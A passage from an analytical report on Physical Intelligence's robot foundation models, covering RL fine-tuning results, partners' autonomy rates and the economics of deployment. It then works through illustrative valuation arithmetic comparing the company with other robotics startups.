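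They then stopped changing the large model and trained two very small models that use the token. The *critic* estimates how likely a series of movements is to succeed. The *actor* adjusts the movements π0.6 proposes, a fifth of a second at a time. Both are small enough for the computer to update hundreds of times per second while the robot practises.

The actor looks for the movements with the highest value of:

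critic's estimate − β × (distance from π0.6's proposal)²

The second part discourages large changes, and β sets how strongly. Suppose the critic's estimate rises by 0.3 for each millimetre that the actor moves a plug to the left, and β is 0.1. Moving it by *x* millimetres is worth 0.3*x* − 0.1*x*², which is highest at 1.5 millimetres. The robot therefore tries a small correction instead of moving the plug at random. Removing this penalty reduced performance on the network cable more than removing any other part of the method.

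The training for the network cable took two hours in total, but only 15 minutes of that was useful robot data. The rest went on resetting the scene and other overhead. Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) gives the typical times for the final insertion:

| Who controlled the robot | Median number of movements | Time at 50 movements per second |
|---|---|---|
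| π0.6 before practice | 228 | 4.6 seconds |
| A teleoperator | 146 | 2.9 seconds |
| π0.6 with the RL token, after practice | 66 | 1.3 seconds |

Half of the trained robot's attempts were faster than every human demonstration. Before practice, the robot often approached the socket, backed away and tried again. Afterwards it pushed the plug in smoothly, pressing and wiggling if the plug caught. None of the demonstrations showed this technique. The robot had no touch sensors, so this is further evidence against the strongest form of Rodney Brooks's argument.

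The experiment also supports the company's claim that general pre-training is useful. When Xu and colleagues replaced the RL token with the output of an ordinary image-recognition model, throughput on the cable fell by half. A method that used small models without π0.6 failed to learn the task.

The method made the hardest part of some tasks up to three times as fast, but it sped up whole tasks less, because the hardest part usually lasted only 5 to 20 seconds and each complete task took between 30 and 120. If a 15-second part of a 60-second task becomes three times as fast, the task still takes 50 seconds.

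Success on the screw task rose from 20% to 65% after a few hours of practice. This is a big gain, but a factory couldn't use a robot that fails on about one screw in three. People also had to decide when the small models should take over, mark each attempt as a success or failure, and sometimes step in. Xu and colleagues say the model can learn to make the switch itself, but they leave full automation to future work.

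### Laundry and orders for real customers

In February 2026 Physical Intelligence published results from its partners Weave and Ultra on its website. Each partner wrote its own account.

Weave's robots fold laundry for businesses in the San Francisco Bay Area. Customers bring clothes of many sizes and fabrics, and a slightly misplaced corner can spoil the final fold. Sergey Levine said a Weave robot using π0.6 worked without help 92% of the time at Sea Breeze Cleaners, according to RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026). Weave measures this *autonomy rate* as a share of total time, so over eight hours a person would control the robot for about 38 minutes.

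Weave also tested whether it helped to include its own recordings in pre-training, instead of using them only for fine-tuning. With the recordings in pre-training, the robot missed two or more grasps in a row 42% less often while folding a full load, and staff had to step in half as often. Weave doesn't say how many loads it tested, so it is hard to know how much of the difference was due to chance.

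Ultra's robots pack online orders in warehouses. In one continuous video, a robot packs orders for a full shift at what Ultra calls 96.4% autonomy. Ultra doesn't define the figure. If it is a share of time, as at Weave, an eight-hour shift includes about 17 minutes of human help:

8 × 60 × (1 − 0.964) ≈ 17 minutes

The figure could instead be the share of items the robot packed without help. RoboHorizon reports 165 items an hour, or 1,320 in eight hours, so on this reading staff would have helped with about 48 of them. Ultra also found that throughput rose when its data was included in pre-training, and that π0.6 had a higher success rate than π0.5.

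Both companies got better results partly because they gave Physical Intelligence their data for pre-training. A customer that allows its data to be used only for fine-tuning, so that rivals don't benefit from it, may miss some of this improvement.

A third partner, Robot.com, expects its robots to need much more human help at first. Felipe Chavez, its chief executive, expects an autonomy rate of about 70% in the first phase of a deployment. The company, known for delivery robots on university campuses, is working with Physical Intelligence on a model for R-noid, its new robot with a human-like upper body and wheels. By June it had placed nearly 40 R-noids with about a dozen customers, 凤凰网 reported, citing Business Insider. One loads food into delivery robots at a golf course in New York.

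| Partner and job | Autonomy rate | Human help in eight hours, if the rate is a share of time |
|---|---|---|
| Ultra, packing orders | 96.4%, during one shift | 17 minutes |
| Weave, folding laundry | 92% | 38 minutes |
| Robot.com, various jobs | About 70%, expected at first | 2 hours 24 minutes |

Setting up an R-noid takes 8 to 12 weeks, much longer than the "days" that Emergence gave for its unnamed pilots. Staff visit the site to choose suitable tasks, record data and fine-tune the model, and some tasks may need 50 hours of recordings. Robot.com says its main aim for now is to improve working conditions for its customers' staff, and that labour savings will come later.

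The total minutes of help matter less than how many robots one person can look after. If ten robots each need help 3.6% of the time, at random moments, two or more will need it at once only about 5% of the time, so one operator could probably manage. If each robot needs help 8% of the time, as the Weave robot did, that rises to about 19%, and robots will often have to wait. Seventeen minutes of help in one block is also much easier to handle than 100 separate calls of ten seconds.

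Weave and Ultra have good reason to measure their robots carefully, since they pay the staff who step in. But they also want to attract customers, and Physical Intelligence wants to attract developers. No outside organisation has checked the figures. The companies didn't publish what the robots, remote staff or repairs cost, so their results don't show whether the work is profitable.

### Running robots through the API

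Since October 2026, outside developers have been able to improve their robots through Physical Intelligence's API by fine-tuning a model, then recording more examples of the situations it handles badly. For example, if a laundry robot gets stuck on an inside-out shirt, the developer can record someone steering the robot to turn the shirt right side out, add the recording to the data and train again.

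*Frontier Models for Every Robot* lists 14 companies with early access, including Ultra and Robot.com, and a hackathon. Physical Intelligence also worked directly with some partners, such as Actor, whose autonomous wheel loader scoops material into a dump truck at a commercial site in Utah. Other partners work in cooking, farming and dairy. The variety is impressive for models that learned mostly from robot arms, and it suggests that developers can get a first version working on very different machines.

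The results are weak evidence of reliability, though. Almond had its robot smoothing parts within four days, but neither company says how many parts the robot finishes in an hour or how many it ruins. The announcement doesn't give a success rate for any of the early users. Like the Robot Olympics, it shows what robots can do after a little training, but a customer would need to see weeks of ordinary work.

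Most of the early applications ran on Physical Intelligence's servers, and some had network problems. Real-time chunking can cope with a steady delay of a fifth of a second, but a robot that receives one second of movements at a time runs out of them if the connection drops for more than a second. Stopping may be harmless when the robot is folding a towel, but not when it is holding a pan over a flame. 钛媒体 notes that customers may have to pay for a more reliable network on top of the API fee.

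Running the model on a computer inside the robot would avoid this, but Li argues that larger models need more power and cooling than a robot can easily carry, and that the extra hardware shortens its battery life and raises its price. A server at the customer's site would be a compromise, keeping that hardware off the robot without relying on the internet.

Li's description of Dexmal's rival service shows what a fuller set of tools might include. A developer first trains the robot on demonstrations. If the robot can do the job but often drifts off course, people correct it as it works. If it keeps failing in the same way, the developer can use RECAP to train it on the recorded failures. The steps Physical Intelligence describes for its own API include fine-tuning but not RECAP.

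Dexmal says that robots using its service place more than 1,200 parcels an hour on a conveyor, with a success rate above 99%. These are the company's own figures, and placing parcels is simpler than packing an order. Faster robots also need a higher success rate to keep failures infrequent. At 1,200 parcels an hour, a 99% success rate means 12 failures an hour, or one every five minutes.

### Useful work without revenue

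Physical Intelligence's models had been doing paid work for at least eight months when Dina relayed Bloomberg's report in late October that the company had no revenue. Ultra describes its robots as "revenue-generating", so warehouses were paying Ultra, but apparently none of that money reached Physical Intelligence, which supplied the model.

The models may still be worth paying for. The API had been open for only two weeks, and developers still had to apply for access and explain what they wanted to build. Physical Intelligence may also have let its partners use the models for free in return for their data and experience, which would fit its plan to put research before sales. It has raised about $2 billion, so it can afford to do this for a while.

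The most basic commercial test, whether customers will pay for the model, hasn't happened yet. A partner that gets a model for free may put up with problems it wouldn't accept from a supplier charging thousands of dollars a month. Skild AI's reported revenue shows that customers will pay for robot software and related services, but not that they will pay Physical Intelligence's price for a model alone.

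To find out whether the robots are worth paying for, a customer has to compare the cost of each finished item:

cost per item = total hourly cost ÷ good items per scheduled hour

The total cost includes the robot, setup, repairs, the model fee, human help and any damage. The number of items has to be an average over all the hours when the robot was supposed to work, including those when it was broken or offline. *Uptime*, the share of those hours when the robot is running, is different from the autonomy rate, because a robot can need almost no help while it is running and still lose a day every week waiting for a spare part.

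The result can change completely even if the model stays the same. Suppose a robot packs 165 items an hour and costs $8 an hour, including upkeep and the model. A human packer works at the same speed, and packers and remote operators both earn $20 an hour.

| Situation | Hourly cost | Items per scheduled hour | Cost per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person packs the orders | $20 | 165 | 12.1 cents |
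| Robot, with one operator for ten robots | $10 | 165 | 6.1 cents |
| Robot, with one operator for two robots | $18 | 165 | 10.9 cents |
| Robot, with one operator for two robots and 80% uptime | $18 | 132 | 13.6 cents |

The hourly costs are only assumptions, but they show why an autonomy rate isn't enough to determine whether a robot is worth paying for. The same robot could halve the cost of packing or make it higher than it would be with a person.

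Weave and Ultra could answer most of the question by publishing three months of records from several sites, including the bad days. The records would need to show the number of good items per scheduled hour, the number and length of calls for help, the number of robots per operator, the hours lost to repairs and network failures, and the full cost of setting up and running each robot. The robots would be reliable enough to be paid for if the cost per item stayed below that of human work after Physical Intelligence charged a normal fee, and customers renewed their contracts at that price.

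## What the price assumes

Investors usually judge a company's price against its sales or profits. Physical Intelligence reportedly has no sales, so they estimate what it could be worth years from now and how likely that is, then pay less today to make up for the wait and the risk. They also look at the prices of similar companies and compete for places in popular funding rounds. The company's investors haven't published their calculations, but we can work backwards from the price to the chance of success it implies.

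### From a price to a chance of success

Suppose investors want an average return of 25% a year, counting failures, and expect to wait eight years. A company priced at $5.6 billion then has to be worth this much on average:

$5.6 billion × 1.25⁸ ≈ $33.4 billion

To keep the example simple, suppose there are only two outcomes. The company ends up worth $300 billion, or it ends up worth nothing:

chance of success = $33.4 billion ÷ $300 billion ≈ 11%

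On these assumptions, $5.6 billion was a fair price if the company had about an 11% chance of succeeding. The required chance rises to 23% at $11.5 billion and 40% at $20 billion.

This leaves out later share sales, which shrink the stakes of earlier investors. The 2026 round probably sold about 9% of the company, and raising $1 billion at $20 billion would sell another 5%. Investors from the 2025 round would then have about 86% of their original share, and the chance of success they needed would rise from 11% to 13%. If share sales over the whole eight years took 30%, it would rise to 16%:

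$33.4 billion ÷ (0.7 × $300 billion) ≈ 16%

All of these inputs are illustrative, and changing them makes a big difference. Each row below changes one assumption in the basic example.

| Assumption | Chance needed at $5.6 billion | At $11.5 billion | At $20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic example | 11% | 23% | 40% |
| Later share sales take 30% | 16% | 33% | 57% |
| Success means $126 billion, Waymo's valuation in February 2026 | 26% | 54% | 95% |
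| Success takes 12 years | 27% | 56% | 97% |
| Investors accept 15% a year | 6% | 12% | 20% |

If Physical Intelligence fails, investors might still recover some money, because a large company could buy the research team. In October 2026, PitchBook, which tracks private investment, reported an $8.2 billion deal by the chip company AMD for World Labs, which develops world models. If a failed Physical Intelligence could also sell for $8.2 billion, the chance of success investors need would fall from 11% to 9% at the lower price, and from 40% to 38% at the higher one.

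The rise from 11% to 40% could mean that investors consider success almost four times as likely, but they may instead expect a larger or faster success, or accept a lower return. Even so, their expectations must have improved a lot in 11 months. During that time the company released π0.7 and opened its API, but it still hadn't shown that customers would pay for the model.

### How big is $300 billion?

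The most valuable listed robotics company in the Americas, Europe and Israel makes medical robots. It was worth $201 billion at the end of 2025 and had annual revenue of $9.6 billion, according to *State of Robotics* (2026), a review by the venture capital firm F-Prime. In the basic example, Physical Intelligence would have to become worth about 50% more than that company.

Nayler and Vickery (2026), in *Robots*, a report by the investment firm Activant, value Figure at 15 times its future annual revenue. They also assume that a robot model could earn $500 a month per robot, or $6,000 a year. With the same assumptions, a $300 billion company would need:

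$300 billion ÷ 15 = $20 billion in revenue a year

$20 billion ÷ $6,000 ≈ 3.3 million robots

The world has about 5 million industrial robots, and the number is growing by about 9% a year. At that rate there will be about 10 million in eight years, and Physical Intelligence would need customers to run its model on a third of them. It could also reach that total with new kinds of robots for homes, laundries and kitchens, which is closer to its plan.

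Nayler and Vickery's estimate is much lower: robot models need to run on 2.7% to 6.2% of industrial robots to justify current valuations. But reaching that share would only make the companies worth what investors have already paid, so someone who bought shares at an $11.5 billion valuation and sold them at the same valuation eight years later would earn nothing.

### Comparing the prices of robot companies

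Genesis AI, a Paris startup, is the latest of the main competitors to raise a large sum. It develops a robot, a robotic hand and the model that controls them. Voss (2026) reports in *Genesis AI Raises $500M to Rethink Robot Learning* that the company's $3.5 billion valuation includes the new money.

| Company | Date | Valuation | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure | September 2025 | $39 billion | None at the time, according to Nayler and Vickery |
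| Physical Intelligence | November 2025 | $5.6 billion | Reportedly none |
| Skild AI | January 2026 | Over $14 billion | About $30 million in 2025, and a run rate of $100 million by September 2026 |
| Physical Intelligence | 2026, probably May | $11.5 billion | Reportedly none |
| Generalist AI | June 2026 | $2 billion | Unknown |
| Physical Intelligence | October 2026 (talks) | About $20 billion | Reportedly none |
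| Genesis AI | November 2026 | $3.5 billion | Unknown |

These valuations change quickly, so comparisons between them depend on their dates. Skild's valuation more than tripled in the seven months before its January round, according to The Next Web. In January, it was two and a half times Physical Intelligence's latest valuation. By October, Physical Intelligence was discussing a higher valuation than Skild's, but Skild's was set before most of its reported revenue growth.

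Old valuations can also stay in use long after anyone would pay them. At the end of 2025, 41% of American *unicorns*, private companies valued at $1 billion or more, hadn't raised money since at least 2022, according to a report by PitchBook and the American venture capital association (PitchBook-NVCA, 2026). Data providers can also disagree about the same round. *Robotics & Physical AI VC Trends*, a PitchBook report (Javaheri, 2026), puts Physical Intelligence's 2025 valuation at $5.4 billion instead of $5.6 billion, which would lower the chance needed only from 11.1% to 10.7%.

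The fairest comparison may be with Generalist AI, because the two companies probably raised money within weeks of each other. In the basic example, Generalist's $2 billion price requires a 4% chance of success, compared with 23% for Physical Intelligence. Generalist had published strong results and far more hours of data, so it isn't obvious that its chances were nearly six times worse. Investors may have expected Generalist to have a smaller business even if it succeeded, or paid extra for Physical Intelligence's better-known team.

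Some investors have backed several of these companies. Dotson lists Jeff Bezos's investment firm among Generalist's existing backers, so Bezos has invested in at least four of the five companies in the table. Khosla Ventures, which backed Physical Intelligence at the start, also co-led the Genesis round. This is sensible in a field where each company will probably fail, but it means an investment in Physical Intelligence isn't necessarily a prediction that it will beat the others.

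### Shares with special rights

The price of the newest shares sets the valuation, and those shares often come with rights that others lack. One common right is to get the original investment back before ordinary shareholders receive anything.

Suppose another company had bought Physical Intelligence for $2 billion soon after the 2025 round. The new investors' 10.7% stake would have brought in about $214 million if they held ordinary shares. If they had the right to be repaid first, they could have recovered their full $600 million. A share with that protection is worth more than an ordinary one, so using its price for every share overstates the company's value.

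*Squaring venture capital valuations with reality* (Gornall and Strebulaev, 2020) used legal filings to estimate the fair value of 135 American unicorns. The reported valuations were on average 48% above these estimates, and 14 were more than twice the estimate. By these estimates, 65 of the companies were worth less than $1 billion. In 30% of the companies, the latest investors had the right to be repaid before all other investors, and in 15% they had a guaranteed return if the company went public.

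If the average gap between reported valuation and fair value applied to Physical Intelligence, its $5.6 billion valuation would correspond to a fair value of about $3.8 billion. But the terms it gave investors aren't public, and a popular startup can often refuse the terms most generous to investors. Depending on their terms, two companies with the same reported valuation can differ in value by billions of dollars.

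### How much money has gone into robotics

Javaheri counts about $27.6 billion of venture investment in robotics worldwide in 2025, across 1,009 deals. That was twice the $13.7 billion of 2024 and more than six times the $4.2 billion of 2019. Defence and security raised the most, at $8 billion, and robot software and AI $3.4 billion.

F-Prime also uses PitchBook's data but finds hardly any growth, from $19.9 billion in 2024 to $20.4 billion in 2025. It leaves out Asia and includes self-driving vehicles, which raised $8.4 billion in 2024 and $0.9 billion in 2025. Without self-driving vehicles, its total rose by about 70%. Investment in humanoids and robot foundation models grew even faster, from $2.0 billion to $6.1 billion. Physical Intelligence's $600 million was about a tenth of the 2025 figure.

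Nayler and Vickery count $21.6 billion of venture investment in robotics in 2026 by early in the second quarter, about a tenth of all venture investment. If that includes the $16 billion Waymo raised in February, all other robotics companies together raised less than $6 billion in that time.

### Is this a bubble?

If Physical Intelligence's $20 billion round closes on the reported terms, investors from the 2025 round will have roughly tripled their money on paper in about a year, a gain that would take five years at 25% a year. A rise that fast would be consistent with a bubble, in which buyers pay high prices mainly because they expect someone else to pay even more. We would also expect it if the technology were improving quickly, so the rise alone doesn't show whether this is a bubble.

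Nayler and Vickery make the most detailed case that robotics companies are "priced for perfection". They point out that Figure's $39 billion valuation exceeds the $38 billion that Goldman Sachs forecast in 2024 for the entire humanoid market in 2035. But this compares a company's value with a year of sales. At 15 times revenue, Figure would need annual sales of $2.6 billion, about 7% of the forecast market, to justify its valuation.

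They also calculate that the five leading Western startups making humanoids or robot models had raised about $4.6 billion and deployed fewer than 400 robots, or almost $12 million per robot. That ratio was soon out of date, since Figure alone had about 740 robots operating by the end of June. It also has little bearing on Physical Intelligence, whose partners supply the robots.

Nayler and Vickery's argument about time is much stronger. They accept that more data and computing will make robot models better, but they expect progress to be slower than it was for language models, partly because robot data is scarce. The delay matters because investors want a return for every year they wait. In the basic example, waiting 12 years instead of 8 raises the chance of success needed to justify a $20 billion valuation from 40% to 97%. Karol Hausman and Lachy Groom once called 15 years a realistic starting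 assumption. At 25% a year, $20 billion would have to grow to about $568 billion over 15 years, so even a guaranteed $300 billion success wouldn't be enough.

The prices are also hard to justify as a group. The latest completed rounds value the five companies in the table at a combined $70 billion or so. To return 25% a year for eight years, they would have to be worth about $417 billion together. A single $300 billion winner wouldn't be enough, even if success were certain. Investors need several big winners or one much bigger one, or they have to accept lower returns.

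The main reply is that the market could be large enough for several winners. Nayler and Vickery compare the 5 million industrial robots in use with 450 million manufacturing workers, and expect severe labour shortages in the United States, Germany and Japan. They conclude that the valuations aren't irrational, but depend on how soon robots become useful. Their firm has a financial interest, having invested in a maker of specialised robots, the type of company they expect to do best while general robots remain difficult.

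Stock market investors also pay high prices for robotics companies. The median listed company in F-Prime's Western group was worth about 20 times its annual revenue at the end of 2025, and a Chinese humanoid maker was worth 39 times. Skild's January valuation is about 140 times its September run rate, so private investors are paying for much more growth than stock market investors are. *Physical AI funding cannot bypass deployment economics* (O'Shei, 2026) argues that such valuations reflect investors' eagerness to put money into the sector, and that buyers should care about uptime instead.

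On 2 November, shareholders of Churchill Capital Corp XI approved a merger that values the humanoid maker Agility Robotics at $2.5 billion and gives it a stock market listing, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Les actionnaires de Churchill Capital XI approuvent la SPAC de 2,5 milliards* (2026). Agility's robots have moved more than 100,000 containers at one warehouse, yet its price is about a sixteenth of Figure's. Public investors will be able to compare Agility's price with its accounts, which they can't do for Physical Intelligence.

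### Earlier bets on robots

Investors can be right about a new market and still back the wrong company. Rethink Robotics, which Rodney Brooks co-founded in 2008, raised about $150 million but closed in 2018 after sales fell short. Its two-armed robot, Baxter, could work safely beside people, and factory workers could teach it a job by moving its arms. Robots that work beside people still became a real business. Teradyne, an American maker of test equipment, bought Rethink's rival Universal Robots for $285 million in 2015. Rethink's failure is limited evidence about robot foundation models, however, because Baxter didn't use one.

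Covariant is a closer match. Founded in 2017 by researchers with ties to Berkeley, it sold software for robots that pick items in warehouses and used the data to train a more general model. In 2024 Amazon hired three of its founders and about a quarter of its staff, and licensed its models. Covariant had followed roughly the path that Ken Goldberg recommends, starting with one paid job and collecting data from it. Its history shows that a company with customers and a good model may still not grow large on its own, though one case can't show that this path fails. If something similar happened to Physical Intelligence, investors might recover some of their money, but they would have no share in a $300 billion business.

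Self-driving cars are the largest precedent. General Motors lost more than $10 billion on Cruise before closing its robotaxi business. Ford wrote off $2.7 billion when Argo AI shut down, and Uber spent $2.5 billion on its self-driving unit before selling it, according to Nayler and Vickery. Waymo kept going for more than a decade and succeeded. Fortune reported in November 2026 that its cars now give more than half a million rides a week. Its February funding round valued it at $126 billion, including the money raised, according to ION Analytics (2026).

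Investors who gave up on self-driving cars because most of the early companies failed would have missed Waymo. But Waymo had Alphabet to pay for years of losses, while Physical Intelligence has to keep raising money from outside investors. In the basic example, someone investing at the latest price of $20 billion would need a 95% chance that Physical Intelligence will be worth as much in eight years as Waymo was in February.

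Physical Intelligence could start earning money at a much earlier stage than Waymo did, so the comparison may be too pessimistic about timing. A self-driving car has to be extremely safe before it can carry passengers without a driver, but a laundry robot can do paid work while people still correct its mistakes. Earning money this early depends on the partners' customers paying enough to cover both the human help and the model.
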